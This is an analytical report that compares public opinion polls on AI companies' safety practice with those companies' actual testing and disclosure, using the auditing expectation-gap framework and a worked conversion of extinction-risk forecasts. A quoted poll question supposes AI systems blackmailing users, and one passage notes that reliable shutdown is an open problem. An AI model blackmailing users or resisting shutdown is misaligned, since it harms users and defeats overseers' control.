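# What the public expects of AI companies' safety practice, and what the companies do

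## What is being compared, and how a gap can be measured

Safety practice in artificial intelligence (AI) is the work a company does to find out whether an AI system could cause harm and to prevent it. This includes testing a system before release, employing staff to study its risks, publishing the test results and monitoring the system once people use it. Companies differ in how much of this they do, and outsiders see only part of it. Pollsters measure public opinion on the subject by asking people what they think AI companies do, which safeguards they want and how much risk they would accept.

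Comparing those opinions with the companies' conduct is difficult because survey answers mix what people think happens with what they would like to happen, and the public record depends partly on what companies choose to publish. Accountants faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they tried to explain why the public kept blaming auditors for company failures. They called it the expectation gap, and later research offers a way to separate such a gap into its parts.

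### From training to user

A hypothetical assistant that answers tenants' questions about housing law starts with a *developer*, a company that trains an AI model. The model here is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce its own. During training, and often for some time afterwards, nobody outside the company can examine the model. The developer's staff may already be using it to write software or analyse data. Such use by a company's own staff, often before public release, is called *internal deployment*. Only insiders can notice if something goes wrong at this stage.

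A developer can run safety tests on a model or product before releasing it, which is called *pre-deployment testing*. Staff might try to get the model to explain how to make a weapon, or count how often it invents facts. The developer can also invite *third-party testing*, in which people outside the company run the tests but depend on the developer for access and time. A *system card* is a document released with a model or product that describes its safety tests and known risks. A *safety framework* is a company's written policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a test shows danger.

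The next organisation is the *deployer*, which puts an AI system to use or sells a product built on someone else's model. In the example, the deployer is a firm that gives the model a library of housing law, a set of instructions and a name. The firm can test whether this particular assistant gets housing law right, which the developer could not do. It cannot see how the developer trained the model, and it will probably rely on the system card for risks outside its competence. If the firm also lets the assistant fill in forms and send them, a mistake can take effect before anyone has read it. The product is then an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools, such as a browser, to carry out tasks in several steps with limited human input.

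A charity that buys the assistant for its advice desk is also a deployer, and it decides whether staff read each answer before a tenant does. The tenant can check an answer against official guidance, but may have turned to the assistant because they lack the time or knowledge to do that. Regulators, journalists and academics can test the released product from outside and collect reports of harm, but by then people are already relying on it.

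So the answer to "was it tested?" can differ at each step. A product that nobody tested may use a well-tested model, and a survey respondent who mentions "AI companies" may mean either the developer or the deployer.

### Beliefs and demands

A *belief about practice* is what a person thinks companies already do, and a *demand* is what a person says they ought to do. Evidence about company conduct can refute the belief that "AI companies test their products before release", but not the demand that "AI companies should test their products before release", because the demand makes no claim about what happens.

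The word "expect" can express a prediction or a wish. *What Do You Expect?* (Dennis, 2010), a philosophical study of the term as accountants use it, discusses Nelson's signal at Trafalgar, "England expects that every man will do his duty". Nelson first wanted "confides", meaning "is confident", which expresses a belief. His signal officer sent "expects" because the code book had a single symbol for it, and the message became part prediction and part wish. A pollster who asks whether people "expect" AI companies to test their products will get answers that mix the two meanings in the same way.

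Dennis also describes how people may form beliefs about what auditors do. They believe that something is an auditor's duty, that auditors know their duties, and that auditors do what they take their duty to be, so they conclude that auditors do it. Any of these three beliefs can be wrong. In one study that Dennis cites, members of the public thought auditors' duties were far wider than they were, and auditors themselves failed to recognise seven duties they already had. Similarly, a person may think that AI companies test their products because the law requires it, and be wrong about the law, about whether a small deployer knows the law, or about whether companies obey it.

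Information can correct a false belief, but it does not settle a disagreement about what people want, which Dennis says the parties have to argue out by giving reasons. Facts can still affect what people demand, since people usually want a thing because they think it will bring about something else they want, and that belief can be false. For example, someone may demand pre-deployment testing because they assume tests reliably catch dangerous behaviour. If evidence showed that tests miss a good deal, that person would still want safe products but would have less reason to demand testing as the way to get them.

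Published surveys do not always make it easy to separate what people know from how they evaluate it. For *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review centred on North American and European research, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. The vast majority of the opinion questions concerned the "cognitive" side of attitudes, which covers both knowledge and evaluation, so "Do companies test?" and "Do companies test enough?" could both fall under that heading. They also warn that results depend heavily on question framing, sample and timing.

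There is more than one gap to measure between what the public believes companies do, what it wants them to do, and what they actually do. ACCA, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, defines the audit gap as the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what it would like them to do, so both sides of the comparison are public opinion. By that definition, there is no gap for a person who wants every AI product tested and wrongly believes that companies test them all. Detecting the person's mistake requires comparing belief with practice, and measuring how far companies fall short of the person's wishes requires comparing demand with practice.

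Subtracting one figure from the other can also mislead. If 90% of respondents say that companies should test and 60% of companies do, the gap is not 30 points, because one figure is a share of people and the other a share of companies. A pollster can instead ask respondents for an estimate ("out of ten AI companies, how many do you think test?") and compare it with the true number. The alternative is to list specific duties and examine them one at a time, as the best-known study in auditing did.

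### The expectation gap in auditing

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an independent opinion on whether they are true and fair. When a company collapses soon after a clean opinion, people ask why the auditor gave no warning. In 1974 Carl Liggio, chief legal officer of the accounting firm Arthur Young, described an "expectation gap" between the level of performance that accountants expect and the level that users of accounts expect. His definition does not cover how well auditors actually perform.

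Brenda Porter's *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society* (1990) added performance to the comparison. It compared what society expects of auditors with what society perceives them to achieve, and divided the difference into three parts. The *reasonableness gap* comes from people expecting more than auditors could reasonably deliver. The *standards gap* (Porter's "deficient standards") comes from rules that leave out duties people could reasonably expect. The *performance gap* (Porter's "deficient performance") comes from auditors doing existing duties badly. Porter used "performance gap" more broadly, to cover both deficient standards and deficient performance, so the term can differ in meaning between the original and later work.

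Dividing the gap into parts depends on which expectations are reasonable. Under Porter's test, a duty is reasonable to expect of auditors if it is compatible with their role in society and its benefits justify the cost of performing it. Each part of the gap has its own remedy: education for unreasonable expectations, broader standards for reasonable duties not yet required, and stricter enforcement for poor work.

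The evidence came from a mail survey in New Zealand in 1989. Porter identified auditors' existing duties from statute, case law and professional pronouncements, independently of anyone's opinion, and asked respondents about a list of suggested duties. Porter's 1993 analysis covered 30 of them. One group of respondents included auditors, company officers and financial analysts, and the other included lawyers, financial journalists and members of the general public. A duty that people wanted but that failed the test of reasonableness counted towards the reasonableness gap. A duty that people wanted and that passed the test, but that no rule required, counted towards the standards gap. An existing duty that people thought auditors performed badly counted towards the performance gap. Porter then estimated how much each of the three contributed to the overall gap.

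*The audit expectation gap* (Quick, 2020), a review of the survey research, reports that the 1993 analysis attributed 50% of the gap to deficient standards, 34% to unreasonable expectations and 16% to poor performance. On these figures, most of the public's dissatisfaction would have remained even if auditors had done everything the rules required. The 16% is a share of that dissatisfaction, not the share of duties that auditors neglected. It is also based on how well people thought auditors performed, which may differ from how well they did. The proportions can vary by country. Quick lists a later study by Porter and Catherine Gowthorpe, covering 51 actual and potential responsibilities, in which unreasonable expectations were the main driver in the United Kingdom and deficient standards were the main driver in New Zealand.

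The three parts fit AI fairly well. The expectation that a chatbot will never give any user a harmful answer belongs to the reasonableness gap. Developers can't meet it, because users can phrase a request in endless ways and testers can try only some of them. Similarly, 71% of investors in a 1994 American study that Quick includes wanted absolute assurance that accounts were free of material misstatement due to fraud. If people expect outside experts to test a powerful model before release, and this is feasible at a bearable cost but no rule requires it, a developer that skips such tests adds to the standards gap. If a developer has promised a system card with every new model and releases a model without one, that is a performance gap.

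That last example departs from Porter in two ways. It measures performance from the record, where Porter used public perception, and it counts a company's own promises among the standards the company has to meet. Counting promises makes a small performance gap hard to interpret, because it may reflect good conduct or modest promises. A missing system card is a performance failure if the company had committed to publishing one, but at most part of the standards gap if it had not.

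Measuring a gap also requires deciding who judges what is reasonable. Accountancy Age's *Brydon and the audit gap* quotes a critic who called the profession's talk of public misunderstanding "self-serving" and saw a "delivery gap" instead. Sir Donald Brydon, who led a review of British auditing, regarded the expectation gap as a distraction. Dennis speculates that the profession may prefer to treat disputes over what people want as confusion about what auditing is. An AI developer has the same temptation. It will count a delayed release as a cost of testing, while a person exposed to the product's mistakes may weigh that delay very differently, and Porter's cost test doesn't specify whose estimate to use.

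### What companies publish and what they do

The most common mistake in measuring what companies do is to treat missing documents as missing tests. A company may test and publish nothing because competitors would learn from the results, details of a dangerous ability would help people misuse it, its lawyers worry about liability, or nobody required it to publish.

In a hypothetical group of 20 AI products, the makers of two publish safety test results for the product itself. A researcher using only published documents can conclude that between two and 20 of the products, or 10% to 100%, were tested. The researcher then writes to the other 18 makers. Six reply that they tested, and 12 do not answer. If the replies are true, the range narrows to between 40% and 100%. The upper end stays at 100% because all 12 silent companies may have tested. Only inside access or a company's admission that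 it did not test could lower it.

Publication can also make a company's safety practice look better than it is. A company may report tests on an earlier version of the product, or on the risks where it did well. Readers may also take a document to cover more than it does. In a 1991 British study that Quick summarises, an expanded auditor's report changed how MBA students saw the audit and raised their expectations about matters the report did not cover. A long system card might have the same effect.

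None of this matters when people want publication itself. If they say companies should publish their test results, counting the published results measures that practice directly.

### Models, products or uses

Researchers often report a share "of AI systems", and the figure depends on what they count as one system. Suppose 20 products run on four models, each from a different developer, and only one developer has published safety test results for its model. If 12 of the products run on that model, and those 12 account for 900 of the 1,000 conversations that people have with all 20 products in a day, then published results cover 25% of the models, 60% of the products and 90% of the conversations.

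| What one counts | Total | Covered by published tests of the underlying model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Products | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Conversations in a day | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Counting only the products whose makers published tests of the product itself gives two out of 20, or 10%. All four percentages correctly describe the same invented market. Counting models suits a question about developers' habits, and counting conversations suits a question about what a typical user encounters. A catalogue such as the AI Agent Index, which lists agents one by one, gives an obscure product the same weight as a famous one. That makes it useful for finding neglected parts of the market but a poor guide to most people's exposure. A survey respondent may be thinking of the one chatbot they use every day.

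Rates of harm also need careful interpretation, because the same rate produces more errors in a product that people use more. At a rate of one serious error in 10,000 conversations, a product that handles 1,000 conversations a day makes one error every ten days, and a product that handles ten million makes 1,000 a day. Someone who tells a pollster that this rate is acceptable may have been picturing either number of errors.

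## What people believe AI companies do, and what they want done

Polls provide much more evidence about what people want done than about what they think AI companies already do. Pollsters regularly ask whether AI companies should test their models or whether governments should regulate them. People's beliefs about current practice mostly have to be inferred from related questions about whether current laws are adequate, how many safeguards they expect companies to use, and how much they think testing can achieve.

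### Beliefs about the rules

The widest survey of these beliefs is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the accounting and consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. According to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the researchers surveyed over 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. On average, 43% agreed that current regulation and safeguards were adequate, 38% disagreed and 19% were neutral.

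The 43% combines answers to four statements: that AI regulation is adequate, that current law helps make the use of AI safe, that governance processes protect sufficiently against problems, and that there are enough safeguards for the respondent to feel comfortable. "Somewhat agree" counted as agreement. None of the statements mentions testing, and the last is about how the respondent feels. A person who agreed may have been thinking of data protection law, a regulator, the companies' own precautions or nothing in particular.

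Most respondents (83%) were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. Even if the other 17% were all among the 43% who called the rules adequate, at least 26% of all respondents, or about six in ten of that group, called the rules adequate without knowing of any. By the same arithmetic, at least 40% of all respondents did not call the rules adequate and did not know of any either, so most people in both groups knew of no AI rules. The overlap is approximate because the 43% is a composite figure.

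Only 5% of Czechs were aware of any AI rules, although the European Union, which includes the Czech Republic, had already adopted its AI Act. Only 36% of Czechs thought the rules adequate. At least some of them were underestimating their legal protection, whereas people usually assume that the public overestimates it.

Views differed greatly across the 47 countries surveyed. Agreement that the rules are adequate ranged from 73% in India to 23% in Japan, Finland and New Zealand, with the United Kingdom at 33% and the United States at 29%. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in emerging economies were also more confident that industry would develop and use AI in the public interest, and that the differences remained after the researchers controlled for age and education.

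Some of this contrast may come from how people answer surveys. In Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, majorities agreed that AI regulation is needed, that existing regulation is adequate and that there is already too much of it. Someone could hold all three views, but the answers may also reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement an interviewer presents. The low American and British figures are harder to explain this way.

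### Beliefs about what companies build and test

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The questions were about "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. Three quarters of respondents thought such systems would be built, and 15% thought something would prevent it. Half of all respondents expected developers to build them with minimal safeguards.

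In the same survey, 56% of respondents said expert-level AI should never exist, or should exist only after it has been confirmed to be safe and controllable.

The prediction is limited evidence of what people believe AI companies do. Respondents first read a description that said critics warn of significant risks, which may have made carelessness seem more likely. The question was also about systems that most respondents thought were still in the future. Someone can think that companies test today's chatbots properly and still expect those companies to cut corners in a race to build something much more powerful.

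In a poll of Americans by the research firm Public First, published in May 2024, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found that 44% had been unaware that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Only 23% thought it was a good idea to try. The poll is more than two years old, and awareness has probably grown since. It still matters for interpreting other polls, because people judge a company's precautions by what they think it is making. Someone who thinks a company is making a homework helper may be satisfied with checks that they would find inadequate for a superintelligence.

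There are few published answers to direct questions about practice, such as "Do companies test AI products before selling them?", "Does a government agency approve them?" or "Out of every hundred employees at a leading AI company, how many work on safety?" It is therefore hard to say how many people believe, for instance, that a regulator approves chatbots as it approves medicines.

The nearest substitute comes from an experiment on a different subject. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. The study analysed 815 responses from Americans without a computer science background, recruited between January and May 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Before reading anything, participants said to what extent testing an AI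 system can eliminate flaws, prevent hacking and prevent harm to people. They chose from five answers, ranging from "Not at all" to "To a very large extent", or said they were unsure.

The average participant in the experiment did not think that testing works "to a large extent". Average scores in the five groups ranged from 2.07 to 2.33, which is close to "to a moderate extent" if the lowest answer counts as 0 and close to "to a small extent" if it counts as 1. The lowest answer seems more likely to count as 0, because participants averaged about 3.2 on statements as mild as "Humans may become overly reliant on AI systems for important decisions", which would be barely above neutral on a scale starting at 1.

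Dennis's analysis of expectations raised the possibility that people want a safeguard, such as testing, because they overrate it. Participants in this experiment did not seem to overrate testing much. However, they were younger than the general population (their median age was 37), and the questions were about what testing can do, not how much of it companies do.

Their opinions also changed easily. Each participant read a set of articles and then answered three new questions about testing, such as whether it can prevent false statements. Average confidence rose by 0.13 to 0.27 points in the four groups that read neutral explanations of AI, and fell by 0.32 points among the 97 people who read warnings about catastrophic risks. The new questions may have been easier to agree with than the earlier ones, so it is fairer to compare the groups with each other. Their changes differed by about half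 a point on a scale four points wide. If reading a few articles in one sitting can shift opinions that much, many people probably have no settled view of what testing achieves.

### What people want done

Americans have clearer views on who should do the testing. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a nationally representative survey that Gallup conducted in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American competitiveness in technology. When Gallup asked who should run safety tests and evaluations before AI systems are released, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could choose more than one answer.

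Nearly two thirds therefore did not choose company testing, even though they could have picked it alongside outside testing. Even a thorough test report from the developer itself would not give most of these people what they asked for.

Gallup also found that 97% wanted AI safety and security to be subject to rules, but people agreed less on who should write them. When asked, 54% chose the US government, 53% chose companies working together on shared rules, and 16% would let each company write its own. Again the answers overlap, and a good part of the public seems to want both government and industry involved.

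The survey company Verasight found even higher support for particular duties in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll it sponsored itself. It surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, and 89% supported making AI companies publish the safety test results for their most powerful systems. The same share supported requiring companies to have those systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Somewhat fewer, 80%, supported letting the federal government block the release of a system "if it is found to pose a risk".

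British opinion looks similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society and argues for stronger regulation, commissioned a poll of 1,928 UK adults in late 2025. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), an opinion article by one of the institute's associate directors, reports that 89% thought it important to have independent regulation of AI, 82% supported mandatory safety testing, and 89% wanted government or regulators to be able to halt the use of harmful tools. The British respondents were judging AI products and services generally, whereas Verasight asked only about the most powerful systems.

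CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* made the first of those results sound more specific by describing the 89% as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. A person can consider independence important without having a particular regulator in mind. KPMG asked separately about a dedicated, independent AI regulator, and 64% of respondents across 47 countries agreed, the lowest figure among the five forms of regulation it listed. International law had the highest, at 76%.

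Most of these demands would probably pass Porter's test of reasonableness. Publishing test results that already exist, for example, costs a company little.

Some popular demands go further. In the Ada Lovelace Institute poll, 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe". In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted in June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute notes that researchers regard reliable shutdown as an open problem. The poll questions don't establish whether respondents meant "proved" and "guaranteed" literally or only wanted strong evidence and a serious effort. If they meant the words literally, this part of their demand belongs to the reasonableness gap.

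People can also easily support ten safeguards when they don't have to choose between them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. When asked to choose up to three measures that would best ensure that AI serves humanity's interests, 47% chose legal liability for harm, 44% putting safety before growth, 29% independent watchdogs with real power, and 27% slowing development for safety (Anthropic, 2026).

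This is consistent with the 89% who told Verasight that they wanted outside review, because a person can favour a measure without putting it in their top three. It suggests that fewer people treat outside review as a priority than want it. Many people seem more interested in who pays when something goes wrong than in how a company examined the product beforehand.

In KPMG's survey, 86% of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if they had the right to keep their data out of it, 84% if its accuracy were monitored, and 84% if a human could correct or override it. Independent third-party assurance ranked last of the eight mechanisms, at 74%. Pre-deployment testing is only one part of what people mean by safety, and several of the more popular mechanisms apply to the deployer after release.

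### The claim that the public is naive

Some accounts of public opinion assume that people take AI safety for granted and would be shocked to learn how little companies do. If that were right, people would probably trust the companies and think existing protection is sufficient.

In the United States, only 15% of respondents in the Anthropic survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. This was the lowest figure for any institution listed, below state and local government (19%), the federal government (20%) and international bodies (20%), and far below independent experts (43%). YouGov's sample was large, with a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points.

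The 15% is limited evidence about safety practice because the question was about the authority to decide. Someone can think that a company tests carefully and still want an elected government to set the limits. Trust in governments was nearly as low, so some of the answers may reflect a general distrust of institutions, but that alone would not explain why independent experts were trusted much more.

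People express suspicion more directly when asked about motives. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies proposed for their own industry, 43% said the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said mainly to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they did not have enough information to judge. Parker reports that 51% of people in Britain did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and that 84% were concerned about the government putting the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's.

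Americans don't seem to think the government is doing enough about AI either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 adults from 19 to 23 March, in which 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% said it was. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports the same view among supporters of both main parties. Its survey covered 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and two in three thought the government had done too little, according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*. In a CBS News poll, most Americans doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, although Republicans were divided.

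The public is no more satisfied with companies that deploy AI than with those that develop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76% said businesses were not doing enough to be transparent about their use of AI. These respondents are unlikely to assume that a firm adding a chatbot to its website has published everything it knows about the risks.

The evidence of complacency is stronger elsewhere. In India, Nigeria, China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, between 67% and 73% of respondents told KPMG's researchers that existing safeguards were adequate. Across all 47 countries surveyed, 52% agreed that AI systems are safe and ethically sound. But in 17 countries that the researchers had also surveyed in 2022, the share of people willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52% to 43% by 2024, and the share who felt worried rose from 49% to 62%.

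Among Americans, knowing little about AI seems to go with trusting AI companies, but only in a small part of the population. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on 16 facts about what AI can currently do and placed the 15% with the fewest correct answers in a low-knowledge group. This group's first choice to decide whether and how to develop expert-level AI was the technology companies developing it, while respondents with moderate and high scores put international scientific organisations first.

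Some 39% of the group with low scores supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of people who used AI daily, 39% of technology workers and 52% of those who worked in AI or machine learning. Many people who knew little about AI's abilities were thus willing to leave matters to the companies, and so were many who worked with it. Those who worked with AI may have seen good practice first-hand, or they may have had a financial interest in the industry. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

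People can be sure that AI companies put profit first without knowing whether the companies test their models, who checks the results or what the law requires. In the Verasight survey, 56% of respondents said they were not familiar enough with a dispute over the safety of an Anthropic model to say whether they trusted the government or the company more to judge it, while 30% chose the government and 14% the company.

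So the claim that the public is naive fails for most people in the United States and Britain if "naive" means trusting, but holds up much better if it means uninformed. Many already suspect that companies do less than they should, though they could easily be wrong about the details, and too harsh on one company while too generous to another. Checking their suspicion against what companies actually do would require knowing which specific practices people believe companies follow, and pollsters have mostly not asked.

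### Objections to the polls

Support for making AI companies test their products may be much larger in polls than it would be if people had to give something up for it. Testing might delay a useful product, raise its price or help a foreign competitor, but telling a pollster that companies should test has none of these effects.

Several pollsters have tried to meet this objection by stating a cost or a rival choice in the question.

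| Poll | Trade-off in the question | Chose more safety | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI capabilities develop more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, UK, 2025 | No rollout before proof of safety, even if this slows things down | 89% | not reported |
| AI Policy Institute, US, 2026 | Required government review of the most capable models, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
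| Public First, US, 2024 | Develop AI responsibly, even if China or others take the lead, or stay at the frontier | 35% | 43% |

Public demand for AI safety holds up when safety means delay, but less well when it means losing the lead to China. Responses to the Public First question may partly reflect when it was asked, but later polling suggests that the conflict persists. Public First's 2025 slides describe Americans as torn over whether slowing AI would be worthwhile if it let China take the lead. They also describe less enthusiasm than before for introducing specific policies immediately.

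In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Since 80% also accepted slower development for the sake of safety rules, at least 59% of respondents must have held both views. Public First made respondents choose between the two, but Gallup did not. Politicians could quote the two polls accurately to support opposite conclusions about what Americans want.

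British respondents were less willing to give up rules for the sake of competition. Only 38% agreed that keeping up with other countries on AI was important even if it meant lighter rules. The question differs from Public First's, and Britain is not competing with China for first place, so the result cannot show how Britons would answer if they thought their country could lose a lead in AI.

Even these questions don't specify what respondents would personally give up. "Slower development" is abstract, and a respondent may picture a company losing money while their own chatbot stays the same. The polls here are therefore better evidence of which way the public leans than of how much people would give up. A question about paying £5 more a month for a tested product, or waiting a year for a new medical tool, would show more about the strength of the demand. Australia's SARA survey instead asked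 how much harm people would accept.

Wording is a more serious problem for the exact percentages. The AI Policy Institute asked about local data centres twice, offering an identically worded ban but a different alternative each time. The ban got 57% support when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% when the alternative came with safety requirements and other protections.

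Some of the institute's questions are weaker tests than it suggests. It presents each option as facing its strongest objection, but in the question that produced its highest figure, 78% for mandatory standards against 8% for no regulation, the standards were described as a way to prevent bioweapons and keep AI under human control, while the option of no regulation left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. An opponent of regulation would probably have mentioned new medicines or competition from China instead. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight differently worded questions, and that range is a fairer summary than the highest figure.

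The order of questions can also affect answers. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress published the results of Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), conducted from 6 to 11 September 2025. Respondents first said whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". They then said whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Thinking about nuclear weapons and blackmail may have made them reluctant to seem relaxed about safety. The experiment by Hou and colleagues makes such an effect plausible, since reading about severe risks lowered people's confidence in testing within a single session.

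Some polls seem to disagree partly because they offer different answer options. Verasight found 89% in favour of outside review and 11% opposed, with nobody undecided. The AI Policy Institute found 71% in favour of mandatory safety testing before release and 13% against, with 16% taking neither side. Among those who took a side, support was about 85%, close to Verasight's figure. The two polls may well have measured much the same opinion, with Verasight's uncertain respondents counted as either for or against.

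Allowing people to postpone a measure has a similar effect. When Public First let respondents say that a policy might be needed later, 60% wanted an immediate requirement for companies to disclose details of their models, including safety testing. Verasight let people only support or oppose disclosure, and found 89% support. The two years between the polls and the details of the proposals may explain some of the difference, but Verasight's poll would have counted people who were happy to wait as supporters.

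Critics can also point out that groups with a stake in the result paid for many of these polls. The Future of Life Institute, Demand Progress and the Ada Lovelace Institute all want stricter rules. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has used Gallup's September 2025 figures to argue for stronger public guardrails. An advocacy group can choose which questions to ask and which answers to publicise without falsifying anything.

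Sponsors with different interests have found the same broad pattern. SCSP, which worries about American competitiveness, found with Gallup that 80% would accept slower development. Anthropic, itself an AI company, found that AI companies ranked last in trust, though the demand for oversight also suits its own proposal for mandatory independent testing. The university pollsters Quinnipiac and Annenberg both found that large majorities want more regulation.

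A sponsor's influence may show more in which trade-off a poll presents than in how people answer. Public First's 2024 report, which contains the question in which safety lost, opens with a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who urges the United States to stay at the frontier of AI. Demand Progress published the question about weapons and blackmail. Reading polls from both camps gives a better picture than reading only one side's.

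Most of these polls recruited people online, and some used panels that anyone can join. People who sign up for surveys may differ from those who don't, for example in how they use technology. Quinnipiac had live interviewers call random landline and mobile numbers, and it still found 80% of adults very or somewhat concerned about AI. Its results make it unlikely that online recruitment created the demand for regulation, though recruitment may affect the size of any particular majority.

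The last objection is that people's behaviour contradicts their answers, because if they were really so worried, they would stop using AI products. Quinnipiac found that 51% of Americans had used AI tools to research topics that interested them, while only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. Researchers writing for Brookings concluded from earlier polls that many people hold mixed or even inconsistent views on AI.

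In KPMG's data, people who trusted AI systems more also tended to use them more, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some of the most distrustful people evidently avoid AI, and some who report distrust while using it every day may not feel that distrust very strongly.

People can still use AI while distrusting it. Another 49% in the Quinnipiac poll trusted AI's information some of the time, which may be enough for someone who wants a starting point and can check the answer. Using a product is also weak evidence of what someone thinks its maker ought to do. A user may accept an occasional mistake in a chatbot's recipe and still want outside experts to examine whether the same model could help someone make a weapon. The user can't observe that risk or reduce it by closing their account.

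Anthropic's survey included 2,717 people who used AI at least daily both for work and in private life. These heaviest users trusted every institution, including AI companies, more than the general public did, and were less inclined to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted government involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of Americans overall.

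## How much harm people say they would accept

Researchers at the University of Queensland tried to measure public tolerance of risk in the Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) 2025, which covered 933 Australians. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% of them expect AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. Noetel, a psychologist who worked on the survey, compares this with expert forecasts and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, or 30,000 times based on AI experts' forecasts.

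The word "expect" is ambiguous here, as it is in auditing. The 94% could include people who predict that AI will be as safe as flying and people who insist that it should be. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a technical report for the results, but neither that article nor Noetel's gives the question or the answer options. The people who insist are probably the much larger group, because only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. At least 71% therefore expected aviation-level safety without trusting the companies to provide it.

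How to interpret the 94% figure also depends on the answer options. If respondents chose from a list of industries with a death rate beside each, the 94% chose a level of risk. If they only agreed that AI should be as safe as flying, many of them may just have meant "very safe".

### Where the 4,000 comes from

Noetel puts the risk of dying on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and the number of deaths at about 150 a year. These figures are consistent if passengers take about 4.5 billion flights a year. The article does not show how it calculated the AI figures, but forecasts from a 2022 tournament give the same two multiples.

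The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts on particular risks. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI. Superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction (defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100, and a 2.13% chance that it would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The roughly 30 AI experts gave 3% and 12%.

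These percentages can be turned into expected deaths, meaning the number of deaths an event would cause multiplied by its probability:

1. A 0.38% chance of losing 8 billion people gives 30.4 million expected deaths.
2. A 2.13% chance of losing 800 million people, a tenth of the population, gives another 17 million.
3. The total of 47.4 million, spread over 75 years, comes to about 632,000 a year.
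4. Dividing by aviation's 150 deaths a year gives about 4,200.

Repeating the calculation with the experts' forecasts gives 4.5 million expected deaths a year, just under 30,000 times aviation's toll. Noetel also says forecasters put catastrophic AI risk between 2% and 12% by 2100, which matches the tournament's two medians. The headline very probably comes from this calculation, although the article doesn't confirm it.

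The sum has two small flaws. Adding the two lines counts some deaths twice, because extinction is also a catastrophe, and removing the overlap lowers the multiples to about 3,900 and 27,700. The sum also counts every catastrophe short of extinction as killing exactly 10% of people, the lowest toll that meets the definition, which makes the multiples too low.

Noetel says the 2% to 12% range came from people with proven records in prediction tournaments. That is true of the superforecasters, who gave the 2% figure, but the 12% came from the AI experts.

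### What the multiple compares

A nervous passenger who asks how safe flying is wants to know the risk of one flight. The figure of 4,000 comes from comparing total deaths worldwide in a year, and that choice of measure greatly changes the result.

By the superforecasters' figures, each person has an average chance of about 1 in 12,600 per year of dying in an AI disaster between now and 2100. The risk of dying on a flight is 1 in 30 million, so this equals the risk of taking about 2,400 flights a year, or six to seven a day. If a typical flight lasts two hours, that is about 13 hours a day in the air, so flying is about twice as dangerous per hour as living with the AI risk the superforecasters predicted. The AI risk per year is still many times the average person's risk from flying, because an AI catastrophe could kill anyone at any time, while the average person takes about one flight every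 two years.

It still makes sense to count total deaths, because refusing to use a chatbot wouldn't protect anyone from a global catastrophe, whereas people who dislike the risk of flying can choose not to fly.

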